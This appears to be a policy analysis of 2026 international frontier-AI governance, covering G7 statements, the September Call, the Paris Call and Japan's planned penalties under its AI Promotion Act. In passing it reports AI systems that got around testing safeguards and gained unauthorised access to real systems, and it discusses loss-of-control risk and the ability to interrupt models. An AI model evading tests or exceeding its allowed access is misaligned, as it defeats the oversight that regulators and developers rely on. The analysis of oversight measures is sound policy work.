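In the spring the G7 was still mostly praising its existing work. Its digital ministers, meeting in Paris on 29 May, commended the revised reporting framework and welcomed the Friends Group's Action Plan, according to 春夏冬. They also endorsed seven common principles, but these were about protecting children online. Going by 春夏冬's summary, the declaration would get a "no" on all six questions about severe risk.

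The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme. AI executives who joined the talks proposed the American-led standards body that Brookings criticised. The leaders' promise of closer ties sets fewer expectations for developers than the Hiroshima code does.

The first international text to respond to the summer's incidents came from outside the G7. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement that 22 leaders had endorsed. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders asked for three things:

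- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

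The first request is firmer than the Hiroshima code, which lets the developer decide how much an outside tester may see. But the leaders addressed the request to companies and did not promise to legislate, so the word "mandatory" is weaker than it looks. The thresholds in the third request would trigger a meeting of states, and a developer could keep training its model during that meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

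Takaichi did not sign the September Call. The leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Italy did not sign it either, so Japan's absence was not unusual within the G7.

Canada, which did sign, raised a related idea with its G7 counterparts the next day. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, proposed a "technology stability board" to evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and whose own standards are not legally binding.

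On 13 October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they wanted an international body to oversee containment and developers to keep advanced models isolated from external networks at first. Japan's 2017 draft had given developers similar advice.

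### What the G7 could agree on in October

France chaired an online meeting of the G7's digital ministers on 20 October. According to 春夏冬, who worked from the Japanese ministry's provisional translation, the chair's statement describes two groups of risks. One consists of cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The other is misuse by malicious actors to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

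The statement therefore names loss of control, which the Hiroshima code does not. But it leaves out nuclear weapons, which the G7 had added to the White House's list in 2023.

The ministers also discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before they put a model on the market, but did not ask anyone to adopt them. To improve cooperation, the statement suggests building on existing efforts, such as the Hiroshima reporting framework and the work of international standards bodies, an OECD working party and the network of AI safety institutes. Developers and independent experts would take part voluntarily.

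A dedicated high-level group appears only as an option. It would coordinate four existing G7 channels, which separately cover digital policy, national cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries. If a frontier model started attacking banks, officials from all four might have to respond, and the G7 has no standing arrangement to bring them together quickly.

Jiji Press gave a more positive account, in which the ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods for assessing risk. But the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had sought a commitment to a group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents, and that the United States was not ready to join the other six countries in a joint statement. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which summarises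 reporting by Politico Europe, adds that the United States asked to wait for its own assessment and that France intends to resume the talks in December. An anonymous White House official called the French proposal vague and expressed concern about unnecessary bureaucracy.

Le Hénanff had an interest in blaming someone else for the failure, but the White House official's comments support her account of where the resistance came from. Her reference to the other six also suggests that Japan was willing to go along with the group. If so, Japan was not the reason the G7 text stayed weak in October 2026. The episode shows that a G7 chair can do little when the United States objects, but it does not settle what happened in 2023, under another American administration.

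Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that the Hiroshima process had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing, promote G7 values more widely through the Friends Group, and work jointly with developing countries on trustworthy AI. Only the first offer has much to do with severe risk, and none would require developers to do anything.

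### The Paris Call and its signatories

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a separate meeting, which didn't need the G7's consensus. It ended with the Paris Call, whose text and signatories appear in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories were six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral) and four people from civil society organisations.

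The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyber misuse, CBRN misuse and loss of control. They also promised to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository. They committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation.

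ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes separate duties for developers and governments. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, admit qualified evaluators and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

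A company could install a reliable off switch for a model without setting a stopping point, that is, without saying what would make it use the switch. Still, on the ability to interrupt a model, the Paris signatories went further than the Hiroshima code and returned, probably without knowing it, to an idea in Japan's 2017 draft.

The Paris Call is still soft law. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. The commitment to national oversight could matter more than either, but only in countries where an authority has the power to oversee developers.

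Most G7 members stayed out of both texts, judging by the first published lists of signatories.

| G7 member | September Call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| France | No | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | No |
| European Union | Signed by the Commission's president | No |
| Italy | No | No |
| Japan | No | No, though Takaichi took part in the meeting |
| United Kingdom | No | No, though its prime minister took part |
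| United States | No | No, though the Treasury secretary took part |

In Paris, three leading American companies signed a firmer text that their government did not sign. This weakens the argument that the Hiroshima code had to be soft to include the United States and its developers. However, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and a signature gives foreign regulators no power over the company.

### Why Japan took part but did not sign

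Takaichi joined the meeting online and afterwards posted a summary of her remarks, which ASCII.jp (2026) reproduced. She named loss of control as a security challenge. She also said that Japan shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that there could be various approaches to it, including on oversight. She called the Hiroshima process a common foundation for AI governance and said Japan would urge other countries to use it effectively.

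Takaichi did not define loss of control in the summary. ASCII.jp explained the term much as Bengio and colleagues do, and the risk they describe is very different from the hijacked robots in the 2016 scenarios. If Takaichi meant the same thing, she raised a risk that her own government's Basic Plan of July does not mention.

Takaichi's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the next day that Japan had not signed because the government was considering its response in light of the international discussion and should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. According to Jiji Press, he said she attended because Japan thought it important to present its own ideas and efforts. Jiji also noted that she had drawn criticism for missing a video meeting of G7 leaders on 2 October, so her attendance may be weak evidence of how much the subject mattered to her.

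Kihara's stated reason was about substance, not the short notice. France had sent the invitation only late in the previous week, and a government might well need longer to clear a text, but the Paris Call remained open and there was no report by the end of November that Japan had joined it.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, did sign, promising to comply with standards under the oversight of national authorities. But the Japanese government had not made the same promise, and under the AI Promotion Act it had no power to order a developer to do anything.

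That gap may explain Kihara's caution. If Japan had signed on 9 November, it would have committed to a form of oversight that its law did not yet provide and whose design its officials were still debating. Neither he nor Takaichi gave this reason, though she mentioned in her speech that Japan was reviewing the Act.

Another possible explanation is that Japan was reluctant to sign without the United States. It signed the Council of Europe's AI convention only after the United States had, as Jiji Press' *Japan Signs 1st Int'l Treaty on AI* reported. It stayed out of the September Call and the Paris Call, which the United States had not signed either. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Britain also stayed out of both Calls.

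### Penalties in the review of the AI Promotion Act

Two days after the Paris meeting, a Cabinet Office working group considered a draft that was much firmer than anything in the Hiroshima process. 日本時事新聞 (2026), a Japanese news site, described it in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*. The group set out a fuller outline on 18 November, which the same site covered in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). As these reports describe it, the system would presumably work like this:

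1. A company that provides AI above a certain level of capability has to take safety measures and report to the government. The outline has in mind models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for CBRNE terrorism.
2. If the government finds the measures inadequate, it issues a recommendation.
3. If that doesn't work, it issues an order.
4. The company faces a penalty if it defies the order or refuses to report.

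The rules would also cover foreign providers, which include nearly every frontier developer. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines, and Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* suggested it was aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament.

Reports differ on which risks the bill covers. Jiji Press mentioned measures against cyberattacks. According to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese site Sina in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), the amendment was meant to deal with threats such as loss of control and would require companies that develop or operate high-performance AI to report serious incidents.

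A company would be punished only for refusing to report or to obey an order after releasing a dangerous model, not for the release itself. An order might come quickly enough to stop misuse of a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it could do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded or a pathogen that someone had already made with a model's help. The duty to take safety measures matters more in such cases because it would apply before any harm occurred, which would be a change from the harm-based enforcement that Habuka describes in Japanese law.

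Much depends on what counts as a safety measure and where the government sets the capability level. Kyodo, in an earlier report relayed by the Chinese site ifeng in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), said officials had yet to decide which parts of the industry to cover, from basic research to consumer services, or how to protect Japanese users if the rules applied to American developers. The stated purpose was to let the government act against companies that refuse to talk to it, which implies that officials expect most companies to keep cooperating.

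The proposed duties resemble those in the ruling party's February 2024 outline. They also fit the position Japan accepted in early September 2026, when the G20's innovation ministers agreed to limit new AI rules to gaps in existing frameworks, according to Jiji Press. Japan can argue that frontier AI is such a gap.

A new council on AI and digital reform, which Kihara chairs, is working to a different schedule from the working group. In October it put the review of the Act on its list of issues, along with contracts made by AI agents and the work reserved for licensed professions. According to 春夏冬, it plans an interim summary by the end of the year on how to speed up the use of AI, and will turn to the details of stronger governance only after that.

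### The planned summit in Japan

Takaichi also told the Paris meeting that Japan would host an AI summit soon, but gave no date or agenda. She linked the summit to the "Free and Open Indo-Pacific", Japan's policy of building ties with countries across that region. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, which sets out the government's response to proposals from a ruling-party subcommittee, covers the summit alongside the strengthening of Japan AISI.

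A Japanese official raised the same plan at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In his statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he listed misinformation, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity as risks and said that high-performance AI was making them more serious. He did not mention weapons or loss of control. A summit based on that list would have an agenda much like the G7's in the spring of 2023 and quite different from one based on Takaichi's speech in November.

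As host, Japan would have more influence over the opening draft than it had at Evian or in Paris. It could, for example, ask companies to set their own stopping points, as Britain and South Korea did at Seoul. Britain may also want a result, since it plans to put AI high on the agenda of its G20 presidency in 2027.

### The Hiroshima process as foundation or excuse

The texts of late 2026 do better on the six questions than most of what came before.

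| Text | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyber capability | Loss of control or self-replication | Stopping point | Outside checking | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September Call | No | AI systems exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes | No, thresholds would only bring states together | Yes | No |
| G7 chair's statement, October | Yes, except nuclear | Yes | Loss of control | No | Voluntary work with independent experts | No |
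| Paris Call, November | Yes | Yes | Loss of control | No, only a way of interrupting models | Yes | No sanctions, but a promise to clarify liability |
| Outline of Japan's bill, November | CBRNE terrorism | Yes | Loss of control, according to Kyodo | None reported, though an order might act as one | Reports to the government | Penalties for defying it |

Supporters of the Hiroshima process can point out that the Paris signatories named it among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation", and that the G7 chair issued a statement treating it as a basis for further work. Earlier in 2026, Takaichi and Macron had agreed to promote international governance in line with the process, according to a joint statement from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Four of the companies that signed in Paris (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere) had also just filed reports under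 the Hiroshima framework. They were used to describing their safety practices to an international body, which may have made it easier to promise to publish test results in a standardised way.

Such acknowledgements are easy to make, though, and the Paris signatories credited the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, a UN Security Council session and the September Call in the same sentence. The Hiroshima process is listed first, but it is also the oldest. Of the stronger provisions in the Paris Call, only outside evaluation has a clear precursor in the Hiroshima code. National oversight, liability and interruption do not, and loss of control was already in the Bletchley Declaration.

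The timing also suggests that the incidents were the main cause. In the 32 months between the Hiroshima code and the break-in at Hugging Face, the G7 produced no firmer text on severe risk. The September Call, the Paris Call and the outline of the Japanese bill all followed within about four months of the break-in. None of the reports on the bill attributes its duties to the code, and the bill and the code share little distinctive wording. Both put cyberattacks and CBRN weapons at the top of their lists of risks, but most such lists did so by 2026.

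The opposite reading is that Japan used the Hiroshima process as a reason to decline something stronger. At a meeting whose joint text her government would not sign, Takaichi urged other governments to use the process. Japan also has an interest in keeping the process central. 春夏冬 observes that a new international body would start a new contest over design and leadership, whereas Japan can bring its existing framework to a system that builds on existing work.

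This is suggestive, but Kihara did not cite the Hiroshima process when he explained the decision. Britain, which has much less prestige invested in that process, did not sign either. And the Paris Call built on existing frameworks, including Japan's, so signing it would not have meant abandoning the Hiroshima process.

The charge that Japan used voluntary rules to avoid firmer ones is weakest on domestic law, because the government started drafting penalties two days after declining to sign. Critics have a better case about the earlier period, since Japan had a proposal for reporting duties in early 2024 and is only now returning to it. But low public use of AI and the wish to attract investment explain that delay at least as well as the Hiroshima code does, and no minister seems to have cited the code as a reason to leave the duties out.

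Japan's next steps should help show which of these explanations is right. If Japan joins the Paris Call after parliament passes the bill, Kihara was probably waiting for the law. If parliament passes the bill and Japan still stays out, the more likely reason is attachment to the Hiroshima process or reluctance to act without Washington.
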